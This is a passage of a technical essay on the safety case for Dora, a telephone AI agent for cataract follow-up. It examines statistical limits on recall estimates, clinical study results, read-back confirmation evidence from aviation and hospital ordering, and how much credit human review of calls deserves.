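The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in n independent tries. Its lower limit is the true recall at which a result of 18 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the true recall at which a result of 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Writing C(20, k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of 20, the limits are the values of p that solve these two equations:

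sum from k = 18 to 20 of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.683

sum from k = 0 to 18 of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k) = 0.025, which gives p = 0.988

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%. Among 1,000 patients with this symptom, the classifier might miss anywhere from 12 to 317, so the test cannot show whether the barrier is excellent or fails almost a third of the time.

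If the classifier recognises all n examples, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for recall is 0.025^(1/n). Even 20 out of 20 gives a lower limit of only 83%, so no result on 20 examples can establish a recall of 90% by this standard. Measuring rare failures requires far larger samples. In the study by Meinert and colleagues, Dora had 100% recall for both redness and pain, but the intervals start at 16% and 59% because only two patients had significant redness and seven had significant pain.

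The exact interval is cautious, since it contains the true value at least 95% of the time and often more. Other methods give somewhat narrower ranges. For 18 out of 20, the Wilson interval, which Wanten and colleagues used, runs from 70% to 97%. All of these methods account only for chance, and they assume that the examples are independent and resemble real calls. If the 20 utterances came from five patients, or if the developers made them up, the interval understates the true uncertainty.

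### Dora in clinical studies

Hatamnejad and colleagues also tested Dora on 326 patients in Ontario, Canada. The table compares their results with those of the British and Dutch studies. Specificity is the share of patients without a problem whom the software passes.

| Study | Who decided which patients had a problem | Recall | 95% interval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues, 3–4 weeks after surgery | Ophthalmologist who heard the call | 94% | 85–98% | 86% |
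| Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | Clinician who heard a recording of the call | 100% | 92–100% | 79% |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | Clinician who telephoned the patient separately | 100% | 21–100% | 42% |
| Hatamnejad and colleagues, week 1 | Optometric examination in person | 96% | – | 77% |

These are good results for a triage tool, but they answer different questions. Employees of Ufonia also co-authored the British and Dutch papers.

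Meinert and colleagues studied R1, an early version that Ufonia has since replaced, in 202 patients at two hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Recall was 67% for vision problems (8 of 12) and 87% for floaters (20 of 23). *Safety And Efficacy Of An Automated Telephone Call For Post-Op Follow Up* (Lim, Higham and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract on the same study, had given 79% and 89%, so people who cite those figures overstate recall for both. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that Dora's yes-or-no question about vision made it hard for patients to describe subtle problems.

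According to the study's entry in a clinical trial registry, ISRCTN's *An evaluation of Ufonia’s conversational agent Dora for cataract surgery follow-up* (2022), the researchers planned for 591 participants and enrolled 225. Nobody in the study had endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye, or a retinal detachment, so the 94% provides no direct evidence about the two complications that would probably be worst to miss.

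The ophthalmologists in this study did not know Dora's decisions and so could not just copy them, but they heard the same calls. If a patient had blurred vision and didn't mention it, Dora and the ophthalmologist would both pass the patient, and the study would count Dora's decision as correct.

In the basic results that ISRCTN published, 35 of 139 patients later had an unexpected change in their treatment or follow-up. Dora had flagged 24 of them (69%), but both Dora and the ophthalmologists had passed the other 11. Several of the 11 had no symptoms and only mild inflammation visible under magnification, so no phone call could have found them. But one patient complained of sore, watery eyes the day after the call, another still had blurred vision after two days, and a third described distorted vision after six. These patients may not have mentioned their symptoms on the phone, or Dora and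 the ophthalmologist may both have classed them as unimportant.

The comparison with an ophthalmologist can also make Dora look worse than it is. Clinicians called back the four patients whom Dora had passed but the ophthalmologist had not, and none needed further review.

The Dutch study compared Dora with two standards in the same week, and their results were very different. Judging from the reported percentages, the clinician who listened to the recordings found potential concerns in 44 of 100 calls. Clinicians who telephoned patients themselves found a concern in only one of 87. Dora flagged that patient and also 50 of the other 86. The 100% recall against standard care is therefore based on one patient, and its exact 95% confidence interval would start at 2.5%.

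Four weeks after cataract surgery, 98 patients had both a Dora call and an examination in person. Dora passed four patients who the examination showed needed an unexpected change in treatment or follow-up. Three had inflammation without symptoms, and one of these also had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. The fourth had double vision caused by the eye that had not been operated on. The clinician who listened to the recordings also missed all four. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a routine telephone consultation but not the final examination, which seems a fair reading of their data.

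The Canadian study compared Dora with an examination the day after the call, which could reveal problems that patients had not mentioned. This makes its 96% the most convincing of the recall figures. However, only 161 of the 326 patients completed the call. If the others were equally likely to have a problem, Dora caught about 0.96 × 161/326 = 47% of all the problems in the group. A hospital that relies on the calls needs another way to reach patients who don't complete them. *Feasibility of an artificial intelligence phone call for post-operative week 1 assessment* (Hatamnejad, Somani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier abstract from the same centre, reports that a third of 198 patients did not get past the identity check, mainly because of language differences and fear of spam calls.

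Higham, Sideri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, followed version R2 in routine use at two NHS trusts. Of the 1,213 patients who completed a call, Dora reported "potential concerns" for 446. Of these, 75 had a problem, so there were about five false alarms for each problem found. Among the 767 patients with no concerns identified, four needed an unexpected change in treatment or follow-up within two weeks. Dora had flagged the call for one of these four, but a person checking its results had changed the call's outcome.

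Higham and colleagues describe this as a negative predictive value of 99.5%, meaning that 99.5% of the patients who passed needed no such change. This measure, which is easily mistaken for recall, looks good whenever problems are rare, as an overall error rate does. Passing all 1,213 patients without a call would have given a value of about 93%. Higham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate recall, because nobody independently assessed every patient. They may also have missed patients who sought help at another hospital.

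### How recall falls after the test

A classifier that had 90% recall in a study can do worse in a hospital with different patients. It can also do much worse for one group than it does on average. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with a red-flag symptom speak with an accent that the speech recogniser handles badly, and that recall is 60% for them and 93.3% for everyone else. Overall recall is 90%, but 40 of the 100 missed patients come from a group that makes up a tenth of the total.

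The published results for Dora do not break recall down by accent or age. Meinert and colleagues excluded people with hearing impairments, cognitive difficulties or limited English, and they doubt that their two hospitals captured the range of British accents. Their data on missing answers suggest that Dora has difficulty hearing patients correctly. Dora had no decision for 47 of 995 possible symptom assessments, usually because it couldn't hear or understand the patient. The ophthalmologists, who listened to the same calls, had no decision for 10. The recall figures for each symptom exclude these cases.

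Completion rates give an indirect sign of unequal performance. Higham and colleagues report that 78% of eligible white patients completed the call, compared with 71% of Black patients and 63% of Asian patients. They found no significant difference by ethnicity (p = 0.129) and concluded that there was no evidence of digital inequality. But their test combined four ethnic groups and three call outcomes, and the groups other than white patients were small. Comparing completion directly between the 64 Asian and 1,337 white patients in their table gives a p-value of about 0.005. This result deserves less weight because the comparison singles out the largest gap after the fact, and many of the Asian patients didn't answer the phone. A hospital with many Asian patients still has enough reason to check whether the service reaches them equally well.

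Hospitals cannot monitor this risk with word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition. It compares the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript with the number of words the speaker said. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) point out that changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" alters one word but reverses the meaning. They took imperfect transcriptions from 21 real Dora calls and 21 mock consultations with a family doctor, and two clinicians rated how much the errors in 298 patient utterances would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and other standard measures tracked these ratings poorly, so a low word error rate is weak evidence of high recall. Their data cannot show how often dangerous errors occur, because the researchers deliberately left out perfect transcriptions.

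The same researchers then used a language model to classify transcription errors. They penalised it most heavily for rating a significant error as harmless, which weights mistakes unequally during development instead of at the threshold. It reached 90% accuracy. The test set had 50 examples, and 45 correct out of 50 gives an exact confidence interval of 78% to 97%. Accuracy also covers all three grades of error, and most of the errors were harmless, so recall for the dangerous ones could be quite different.

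New wording lowers recall more gradually. An intent classifier can only choose among meanings that its developers anticipated, and it learns those meanings from examples. When Wanten and colleagues adapted Dora to Dutch, a bilingual clinician sorted utterances that the English system had not recognised into the right categories, and the team added them to the training data. This only works for utterances that the software marks as unrecognised. If the classifier labels "gritty" as "no pain" with high confidence, the log will not flag the error.

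An update can suddenly change recall, and people tend to keep citing old figures after the version they describe has been replaced. For example, Higham and colleagues cite the 94% recall and 86% specificity as results for version R2, although the study they refer to tested R1. The design has changed too. Wanten and colleagues describe the English Dora as an intent classifier combined with fixed rules that ensure it asks every question, while the Dora calls in *WER is Unaware* came from an agent based on a large language model.

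When a language model runs the conversation, the agent may fail to ask about a symptom at all. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, tested this with four language models in simulated cataract calls. The simulated patient interrupted the question about redness, either with a quick "no" or by bringing up another symptom. The agent failed to ask the full question in 0% to 83% of runs, depending on the model and the type of interruption. When the patient changed the subject while the agent was giving advice about light sensitivity, none of the four models gave the complete advice in any of the 30 runs.

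These tests used text and artificial patients, and one of the four tested models also did the scoring, though its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters on samples of 60 dialogues. The most disruptive interruptions also seem to be uncommon. In 20 of the 35 real calls the team reviewed, patient and agent talked over each other during a safety-critical part, but only 3 of the 27 overlaps were attempts to redirect or correct the agent. Even so, the models differed enough that a developer who replaces one with another cannot assume that recall will stay the same. Even a polite "sorry to interrupt" from the patient changed some models' success rates by tens of percentage points, and one model did worse with it.

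*Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026), a paper on telephone triage for eye problems, includes an example with more serious consequences. A caller reported floaters after eye surgery. An untuned language model never asked when the operation was and rated the case "urgent". A version trained for triage asked about surgery in the last six weeks, learned of a recent operation for a detached retina, and correctly rated the case "emergent", the higher category. This is a single case chosen for illustration, but a test on single utterances could not have detected the difference, because the untuned model never asked the question and so had no answer to misclassify. To catch such failures after an update, developers have to rerun whole conversations, including ones with patients who interrupt, and count how many patients with a red-flag symptom the agent flags by the end.

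## The second barrier: read-back and confirmation dialogues

When the classifier misses a symptom, the patient is the first person who could notice. A telephone agent can give the patient that chance with a read-back, repeating what it understood for the patient to confirm or correct. The running calculation assumed that patients fail to correct 20% of the software's errors. The closest measurements of this failure rate, all from trained professionals, range from 11% to 84%.

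### Five steps that all have to work

Suppose a patient says their eye is "a bit sore" and the classifier records no pain. For a read-back to correct this, five things have to happen in order.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The software states what it understood | It leaves out the symptom, or uses a word the patient doesn't know |
| The patient hears the statement | The line is poor, or the patient is hard of hearing or still talking |
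| The patient compares it with what they meant | The patient is barely listening, or thinks that "sore" doesn't count as pain |
| The patient objects | The patient is polite, in a hurry, or expects a clinician to sort it out later |
| The software understands the objection and changes the record | It mishears the objection, or the same model classifies "yes, but it's sore" as a plain "yes" |

As with an alarm and its operator, every step has to work, so the success rate is a product:

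P(confirmation works) = s1 × s2 × s3 × s4 × s5

Each s is the probability that a step works, given that the earlier ones did. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain fails 23% of the time. To keep failures to 20%, each step would have to work almost 96% of the time. Developers can test the first step and much of the last one without patients, but the middle three depend on the person at the other end of the line.

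Even professionals sometimes fail at the last two steps. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describes a pilot who tried to correct an air traffic controller who used the wrong call sign, the name that identifies an aircraft on the radio. The controller missed the correction, the pilot didn't pursue it, and the two used different call signs in the next exchanges. A patient who says "no, it *is* sore" and hears the software move on to the next question may give up just as easily. People repeating themselves to a machine also tend to speak more slowly and emphatically, which early speech recognisers handled worse than ordinary speech.

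### Four ways to confirm

In explicit confirmation, the software states its interpretation and waits for an answer, as in "You have no pain in the eye. Is that right?" If the patient says nothing, the software can ask again or flag the call, so not hearing the question does not have to lead to a miss.

In implicit confirmation, the software includes its interpretation in the next question: "No pain, good. Have you noticed any redness?" This makes calls shorter, but the software treats anything other than an objection as agreement. An error therefore counts as confirmed if the patient didn't hear it, didn't compare it with their own answer or didn't dare to object. To object, the patient also has to depart from the question the software asked, and in the simulated cataract calls by Ellis and colleagues, interruptions caused some language models to leave out safety questions.

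In an end-of-call summary, the system reads back all the answers and requests a single confirmation. Patients hear their answers together, but one "yes" covers every symptom. A patient who notices an error in the second item has to remember it until the list ends.

In re-entry, the person gives the information again and the software compares the two versions, as when a website asks for a new password twice. On the phone, the agent could ask about pain a second time in different words, or have the patient press a key. The patient then doesn't have to spot an error in someone else's statement. But re-entry needs a safe rule for contradictions, because the two Dutch patients' reports of floaters disappeared when Dora repeated the question. If the first answer suggests a symptom and the second doesn't, the software should flag the call instead of keeping the later answer.

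Designers can mix these forms by using explicit confirmation only when the classifier's confidence is low. This saves time, but a symptom the classifier confidently labels as harmless gets the weakest check.

### How often controllers catch a wrong read-back

An air traffic controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. The telephone agent repeats what it heard, as the pilot does, and the patient, like the controller, knows what was originally said. The relevant figure for a hazard log is therefore the share of wrong read-backs that controllers fail to correct.

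Four studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration counted these failures in recordings of routine radio traffic. The 1993 study covered aircraft en route between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered take-offs and landings, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covered en route traffic again, using ten hours of recordings from June 2016. The exact 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

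| Study | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Not corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) | 2–29% |
| Cardosi, tower | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) | 16–62% |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach | 9,409 | About 1% of read-backs | 40% | – |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 3–60% |

In the three studies with exact counts, controllers missed 12 of 55 errors, or 22%. That is close to the 20% in the running calculation, but the approach study probably contains more errors than the other three together, and including it would raise the average to roughly a third. Cardosi and colleagues also cite earlier recordings from the same kind of airspace, in which controllers corrected only half of the errors.

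An assessor could easily copy a figure with the wrong denominator, as with the 0.7% of false negatives in the first British study of Dora. In the 1993 study, three errors went uncorrected. The barrier's failure probability is their share of the wrong read-backs, which is 11%, not their share of all instructions, which is less than 0.1%.

Some of the uncorrected errors were large. One controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller replied with the local air pressure setting. Another gave an altitude, a pressure setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and then a wrong pressure setting. The controller corrected the pressure setting, which he had heard last, but missed the speed.

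The second example suggests that listeners may miss the earlier items in an end-of-call summary, but a single case can't prove that they generally do. There is better evidence that long messages overload listeners. In the 1993 study, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up about 4% of all instructions but 26% of the read-back errors. Cardosi recommends no more than four pieces in an unexpected message. A cataract agent that asks about redness, pain, vision, floaters and flashing lights would exceed that limit if it summarized all five answers at once.

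Hospital laboratories use read-back when they telephone urgent results. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) reported that it revealed errors in 29 of 822 such calls (3.5%). This is good evidence that read-back catches mistakes that would otherwise reach a patient's record. It doesn't show how often read-back misses an error, because the count excludes errors that callers overlooked.

### A click compared with re-entry

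The best evidence on different designs comes from a randomised trial in hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first counted these mistakes by searching the ordering system for cases where a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and placed the same order for a different patient within the next ten. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) turned out to be real wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the search found 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, and one clinician in six had placed at least one in a year.

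The trial then assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. When clinicians in the first group opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm. The second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. The third group had neither check. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a cancel-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.98), and typing the details reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.71).

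For events this rare, the odds ratio is close to the share of errors that still happen. As a barrier, the click therefore failed 84% of the time and re-entry 60%. Those are high failure rates for a check that showed the patient's identity to a trained clinician. Re-entry probably did better because typing a patient's initials requires clinicians to look at or think about who the patient is, whereas they can click without reading.

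The true failure rates may be somewhat lower, since about a quarter of the events weren't wrong-patient orders. Suppose that share was the same during the trial and that neither check affected those events. Out of 100 events without a check, 76 would be real errors. The click would leave 60 of these, a failure rate of 79%, and re-entry would leave 36, a failure rate of 47%.

A less favourable possibility is that the checks mostly prevented slips that clinicians would have caught themselves within minutes, which are the only errors the search finds. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, which used the same search, defends it by arguing that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes. That seems plausible when a clinician clicks the wrong name in a list, but less so when a clinician has firmly confused two patients and would also type the wrong patient's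 initials.

According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in the trial and 6.2 seconds in the emergency department, falling to 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. An agent that asks about five symptoms twice would probably add more than that to each call. But the patient goes through this on only one call, while a clinician has to repeat the check all day.

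### What happens when the answer is nearly always yes

People who see the same prompt many times, and find it correct nearly every time, tend to approve it without reading. A good classifier encourages this habituation. If the telephone software confirms five symptoms in each of 10,000 calls, it asks for 50,000 confirmations. Only about 100 of them, or one in 500, would contain a missed red-flag symptom.

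Green and colleagues tested a prompt that made emergency department clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm a patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders at five departments in New York fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, a reduction of 30%, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. Two years later the reduction had shrunk to 25%, according to The Hospitalist. As a barrier, the prompt therefore failed to stop 70% of wrong-patient orders at first and 75% later.

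That is a smaller decline than a strong theory of habituation would predict, but the comparison has weaknesses. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other changes in the departments could have hidden part of the decline or caused it. Trainee doctors placed about half of the orders, and new trainees arrive every year, so many users in the second measurement may have had less than two years of exposure to the prompt. Most of the habituation could also have happened in the first few weeks, before the first measurement was complete.

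A patient who gets one or two calls has no time to develop such a habit, but could still habituate within a call. After four correct statements about redness, vision, floaters and flashes, the patient may say "yes" to a fifth about pain before the software has finished it. Developers could test for this by varying the order of the questions and comparing how often patients correct an error in the first and the last one.

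The share of prompts that people approve doesn't measure habituation. When users approve nearly every request from an AI agent to run a command or delete a file, they may have stopped reading, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. Similarly, a 99% confirmation rate on a telephone service could come from an excellent classifier or from patients who aren't listening. Developers can tell which only by looking at calls in which the read-back was wrong.

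### Errors that give the patient nothing to correct

Read-back works best when the software has recorded a wrong value. A patient who said "left eye" and hears "right eye" can compare that with what they remember saying. An omission is harder to notice. If a patient mentions pain and floaters and the software says only "you have some pain, is that right?", the patient can truthfully answer "yes". To correct the record, the patient has to realise unprompted that the floaters are missing and that they matter.

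Air traffic control has the same problem when pilots repeat only part of an instruction. In the 1993 recordings, pilots answered 12% of instructions with a partial read-back and 6% with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger". Cardosi notes that these replies keep the controller from catching a misunderstanding of the part the pilot left out.

The software can read out the negatives instead of omitting them: "You have some pain. You have no new floaters." Patients can then contradict the second sentence. This makes the read-back longer, which is a reason to confirm each symptom right after its question instead of saving all five for the end.

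A read-back can't catch a wrong record that the patient agrees with. Suppose a patient has begun to see a few dark specks and puts them down to age. When the agent asks about floaters, the patient says "nothing unusual", the classifier records no floaters, and the patient confirms it. The dialogue has worked as designed, but the error remains because the read-back compares the record with what the patient believes, and the two match.

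These patients put a floor under the failure probability. Let u be the share of the classifier's misses in which the patient doesn't recognise the symptom, and f the failure rate for all other misses. Then:

P(confirmation fails) = u + (1 − u) × f

With f = 20% and u = 30% (both invented), confirmation fails for 44% of the patients the classifier missed. Even if everyone else corrected every error, it would still fail for 30%. To keep the overall failure rate at the assumed 20% with an f of 10%, u could be no higher than 11%. Clearer questions could lower u. For example, patients can answer "Have you seen any specks, threads or cobwebs, even a few?" without knowing the term "floaters".

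### An insulin dose that the user confirms

A written safety case shows how much can rest on a confirmation step. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, the thesis that also covers Hinata, analyses a text-based prototype for women with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The agent asks for the user's weight and trimester and calculates a daily insulin dose:

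daily insulin = weight in kilograms × k

The factor k is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. The calculation is simple to verify, but a neural network extracts the two inputs from what the user types. The table shows how several extraction errors would affect the dose for a 70 kg woman in her third trimester. The 60 kg error is invented and is not one of the kinds that Aftab identifies.

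| What the agent records | Dose in units | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg, third trimester (correct) | 63 | – |
| 7 kg | 6.3 | A check for implausible values, or the user |
| 154 kg, because she typed her weight in pounds | 138.6 | The user, if the agent reads back the unit |
| 60 kg | 54 | The user |
| Second trimester | 56 | The user, if she knows when the third trimester begins |

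Aftab rates an incorrect dose as catastrophic and requires the agent to confirm both values with the user before it calculates anything. The pounds error shows why the read-back should include the unit. A woman who weighs 154 pounds can truthfully answer "yes" to "Your weight is 154, correct?", while "Your weight is 154 kilograms" gives her a chance to notice the mistake. A separate requirement is that the agent ask for weight in kilograms, which may prevent more of these errors than any read-back.

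Several of the safety requirements depend on one another. One sets an accuracy target of 95% for extracting weight and trimester, and Aftab relies on user confirmation to deal with the remaining errors. But the user could also miss a wrong value that looks plausible. For that case, another requirement is that the agent recognise when its interpretation is uncertain. The prototype has no mechanism for this, so Aftab marks this part of the safety argument as an "undeveloped goal", a claim that still lacks support. The evidence the thesis describes for this hazard includes test reports on the dose calculation and the extraction accuracy, but neither measures how often users notice a wrong value.

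Marking the gap openly is better practice than rating the residual risk "low" because a confirmation step exists, but the proposed remedy may not close it. For another prototype in the thesis, Aftab ran a symptom classifier 100 times on each sentence with random parts of the network switched off, and used entropy to measure the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Average entropy was 0.10 for medical sentences and 2.03 for unrelated ones, such as a question about casino odds. A threshold between those values could trigger a request for clarification. But a weight of 154 is an ordinary answer to a question about weight, and the experiment gives no reason to expect high entropy for it. The same doubt applies when a cataract patient calls a painful eye "gritty".

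### How much credit the evidence supports

None of the failure rates was measured in patients checking a machine's interpretation of their symptoms. The table applies the rates to the 100 patients the classifier missed in the running calculation. The last column again assumes that review overlooks 10% of the remaining patients, independently of the earlier barriers.

| Design and users | Measured failure rate | Missed after confirmation | Missed after review |
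|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the running calculation | 20% (not measured) | 20 | 2 |
| Read-back, pilots and controllers | 11–40% | 11–40 | 1–4 |
| Re-entry, clinicians | 60% | 60 | 6 |
| Click after a forced delay, clinicians | 70–75% | 70–75 | 7–8 |
| Single click, clinicians | 84% | 84 | 8 |
| No credit | – | 100 | 10 |

Only the aviation studies support a figure near 20%, and controllers differ from patients in ways that affect almost every step of a read-back. Controllers are trained, use standard phrases and know that correcting a wrong read-back is part of their job. They listen for exact values, such as an altitude or a radio frequency. Many cataract patients are old, some hear poorly, and most have little practice at correcting a machine. They also must judge whether a vague sensation matches a medical category. Controllers often know the consequences of a mistake, while a patient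 may not know that "no floaters" could decide whether a doctor calls.

Patients do have some advantages. They care about their own eyes, and they are dealing with one call, whereas a controller may already be thinking about the next aircraft. A patient who has just complained of severe pain and hears "you have no pain" will probably object more often than a clinician notices a wrong name on a familiar screen. The order-entry figures could therefore be too pessimistic for blatant errors, but even they could be too optimistic for mild or ambiguous symptoms, where a classifier is more likely to go wrong.

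Like the LOPA tests, these data support entering a failure probability of 1 in the hazard log for an explicit yes-or-no confirmation with patients until someone has measured it. The nearest tested design, the single click, hardly justifies more credit, because its interval extends to 0.98. An assessor whose agent uses re-entry could try 0.7, near the upper end of that design's interval, to see whether the rating changes. Implicit confirmation and end-of-call summaries deserve no credit without their own data, because both make it easier for an error to pass when the patient says nothing.

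A hospital that wants to claim 20% could have volunteers report symptoms to the agent, which would read back a wrong answer to 100 of them. If no more than 11 accepted the error, the exact 95% interval would stay below 20%. The volunteers would need to resemble the patients in age and hearing, and the errors to resemble the classifier's real ones. But volunteers who follow a script know which symptom they are supposed to have, so the test would measure f and leave out u, the patients who confirm a wrong record because they believe it.

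## The third barrier: human review

Clinicians who review a call can catch errors that the patient has confirmed, because they know that "a few specks" after a cataract operation may be a warning sign. The running calculation assumed that clinicians miss 10% of the patients who need a referral, which could be true if they check every call. But hospitals use telephone agents to save staff time, so many will check only some of the calls, and review can't catch errors in the rest.

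### Coverage, detection and timing

In the hazard log for Hinata, the likelihood that a patient with a red-flag symptom gets no referral is rated "low". Aftab gives "mandatory" human review as one reason. Two reviewers compare the transcript with the software's interpretation only if the software was uncertain or the call is part of a routine sample. So the hospital must have a review process, but most calls may never go through it. The explanation of the rating doesn't include how many calls are reviewed.

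Like a read-back, review works only if each of its steps does. Review coverage is the share of the classifier's misses that reach a reviewer, the detection rate d is the share of those that the reviewer notices, and t is the share of noticed misses on which the hospital acts early enough:

P(review fails) = 1 − coverage × d × t

If reviewers see every call that the software marks as uncertain, plus a random sample of the others, coverage has two parts. Let f be the share of misses that the software marks as uncertain and s the sampling rate for the remaining calls. Then:

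coverage = f + (1 − f) × s

The running calculation uses assumed values of f = 0.30, s = 0.05, d = 0.90 and t = 1 (the hospital always acts in time). Coverage is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335, so review fails for 1 − 0.335 × 0.90 ≈ 70% of misses, compared with 10% in the original calculation.

Of the 1,000 patients with a red-flag symptom, 20 were still missed after the confirmation step. The software marks 6 of these 20 calls as uncertain, and the 5% sample includes, on average, 0.7 of the other 14. Reviewers therefore see 6.7 of the 20 and notice 6, which leaves 14 missed patients instead of 2. If confirmation is not counted as a barrier, as the evidence on read-backs suggests, 100 missed patients reach human review and 70 are still missed after it.

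The table shows how the result changes with the inputs, again starting from 20 patients.

| Review process | Review fails for | Patients still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every call reviewed, 90% detection | 10% | 2 |
| Selected calls, as assumed above | 70% | 14 |
| Same selection, reviewers notice everything | 67% | 13 |
| Same selection, random sample doubled to 10% | 67% | 13 |
| Software marks 60% of misses as uncertain | 44% | 9 |
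| Every call reviewed, 25% detection | 75% | 15 |

With these inputs, better reviewers hardly help, because two thirds of the misses never reach them. A hospital would gain much more from improving how it selects calls for review. But even reviewing every call isn't enough if reviewers overlook most of the errors.

### What a random sample can do

Reviewing a random sample rarely catches a particular error. If reviewers check 5% of items and detect 90% of the errors in them, they have a 4.5% chance of finding a miss that the software did not mark as uncertain.

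Suppose that the classifier passes 8,500 of the 10,000 calls, as it did at a threshold of 0.10, and marks 500 of those as uncertain. A 5% sample of the other 8,000 adds 400 calls. If each review takes five minutes, the two groups compare as follows:

| | Uncertain calls | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | 500 | 400 |
| Misses among them | 6 | 0.7 |
| Misses noticed | 5.4 | 0.63 |
| Hours of work | 42 | 33 |
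| Hours per patient found | 8 | 53 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.02 took about two hours per additional patient, or about ten hours if four out of five of those patients would have corrected the software anyway. Random sampling is therefore a poor use of clinicians' time for finding missed patients.

Human review is mainly useful for showing how often the software goes wrong on calls that nobody would otherwise check. Suppose an update makes the classifier misread a common expression, and the misses among the 8,000 calls rise from 14 to 140. Before the update, reviewers had a roughly even chance of finding at least one miss in their sample. Afterwards, they would find about six on average, and the chance of finding at least one would exceed 99%. The hospital could then withdraw the update to protect later callers.

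The other 134 patients benefit only if the hospital reviews the earlier calls, for example by searching the transcripts for the misread expression. If a hospital has a plan for this review and can complete the review quickly, its sample deserves some credit as a barrier against defects that affect many calls. Without such a plan, the sample belongs in the hazard log as monitoring.

What reviewers count in the sample also matters. Aftab's requirements for Hinata include retraining the classifier at least quarterly, or when its accuracy in live use falls by more than 3%. Somebody has to check a sample of live calls to detect that fall. But accuracy can fall only slightly when recall falls a lot. In the running calculation, one caller in ten has a red-flag symptom, so a fall in recall from 90% to 70% would lower accuracy per call by only 2 percentage points, which might not trigger retraining.

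### When review comes too late

A reviewer who finds a missed complication only after it has harmed the patient helps measure the error rate but is too late to prevent that harm. The clinical stakeholders in the Hinata study gave retinal detachment as an example of a complication where a delayed diagnosis could lead to significant vision loss.

Suppose a patient must be seen within two days of the call, and reviewers go through each week's calls in one session. If calls are spread evenly over the week, only those from the last two days are reviewed in time, so t = 2/7, or 29%. Review then prevents harm from 0.335 × 0.90 × 0.29 = 9% of misses, and 18 of the 20 patients remain at risk. With daily review, t would be close to 1 and the number at risk would fall back to 14.

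The two routes to a reviewer may also differ in speed. Staff are likely to look at uncertain calls first, because a patient may be waiting, while a quality audit can wait until the end of the month. If they do differ, an assessor should use a separate t for each route. A review whose only purpose is to collect training data for the next quarter has a t near zero.

Aftab treats late referral as a separate hazard, also rated "low" in likelihood and "major" in severity, and attributes it to a supervisor delaying the referral. Two of Hinata's four system-level safety requirements are linked to this hazard. One requires a fallback when the classifier's confidence is low, and the other requires clear wording in the software's messages to patients, but neither limits how long a supervisor may take. The underlying analysis recommends that the dashboard warn supervisors who have entered nothing, which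 could help if someone is looking at the dashboard.

When the log has separate entries for missed and late referrals, an assessor can easily overlook a late review. The assessor may count the review as reducing missed referrals because it eventually finds them, then rate late referrals without asking how long the review takes. If the log states a deadline, such as "a clinician reviews every uncertain call by noon the next day", both entries can refer to it and the hospital can check whether its staff meet it.

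### Selecting calls by the software's confidence

The share of misses that the software marks as uncertain, f, has the largest effect on coverage. Hinata, for example, refers a call to a supervisor when the classifier's confidence falls below a set threshold. This kind of rule is useful if it finds more misses than a random draw of the same size would. In the running calculation, the 500 uncertain calls are 6% of the calls that the classifier passed but contain 30% of the misses, five times as many as a random draw would be expected to contain.

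Selection by confidence fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. The last step in many classifiers, called softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each number measures only how well a category fits relative to the other known categories, so an answer that fits none of them can still get a high score for the closest one.

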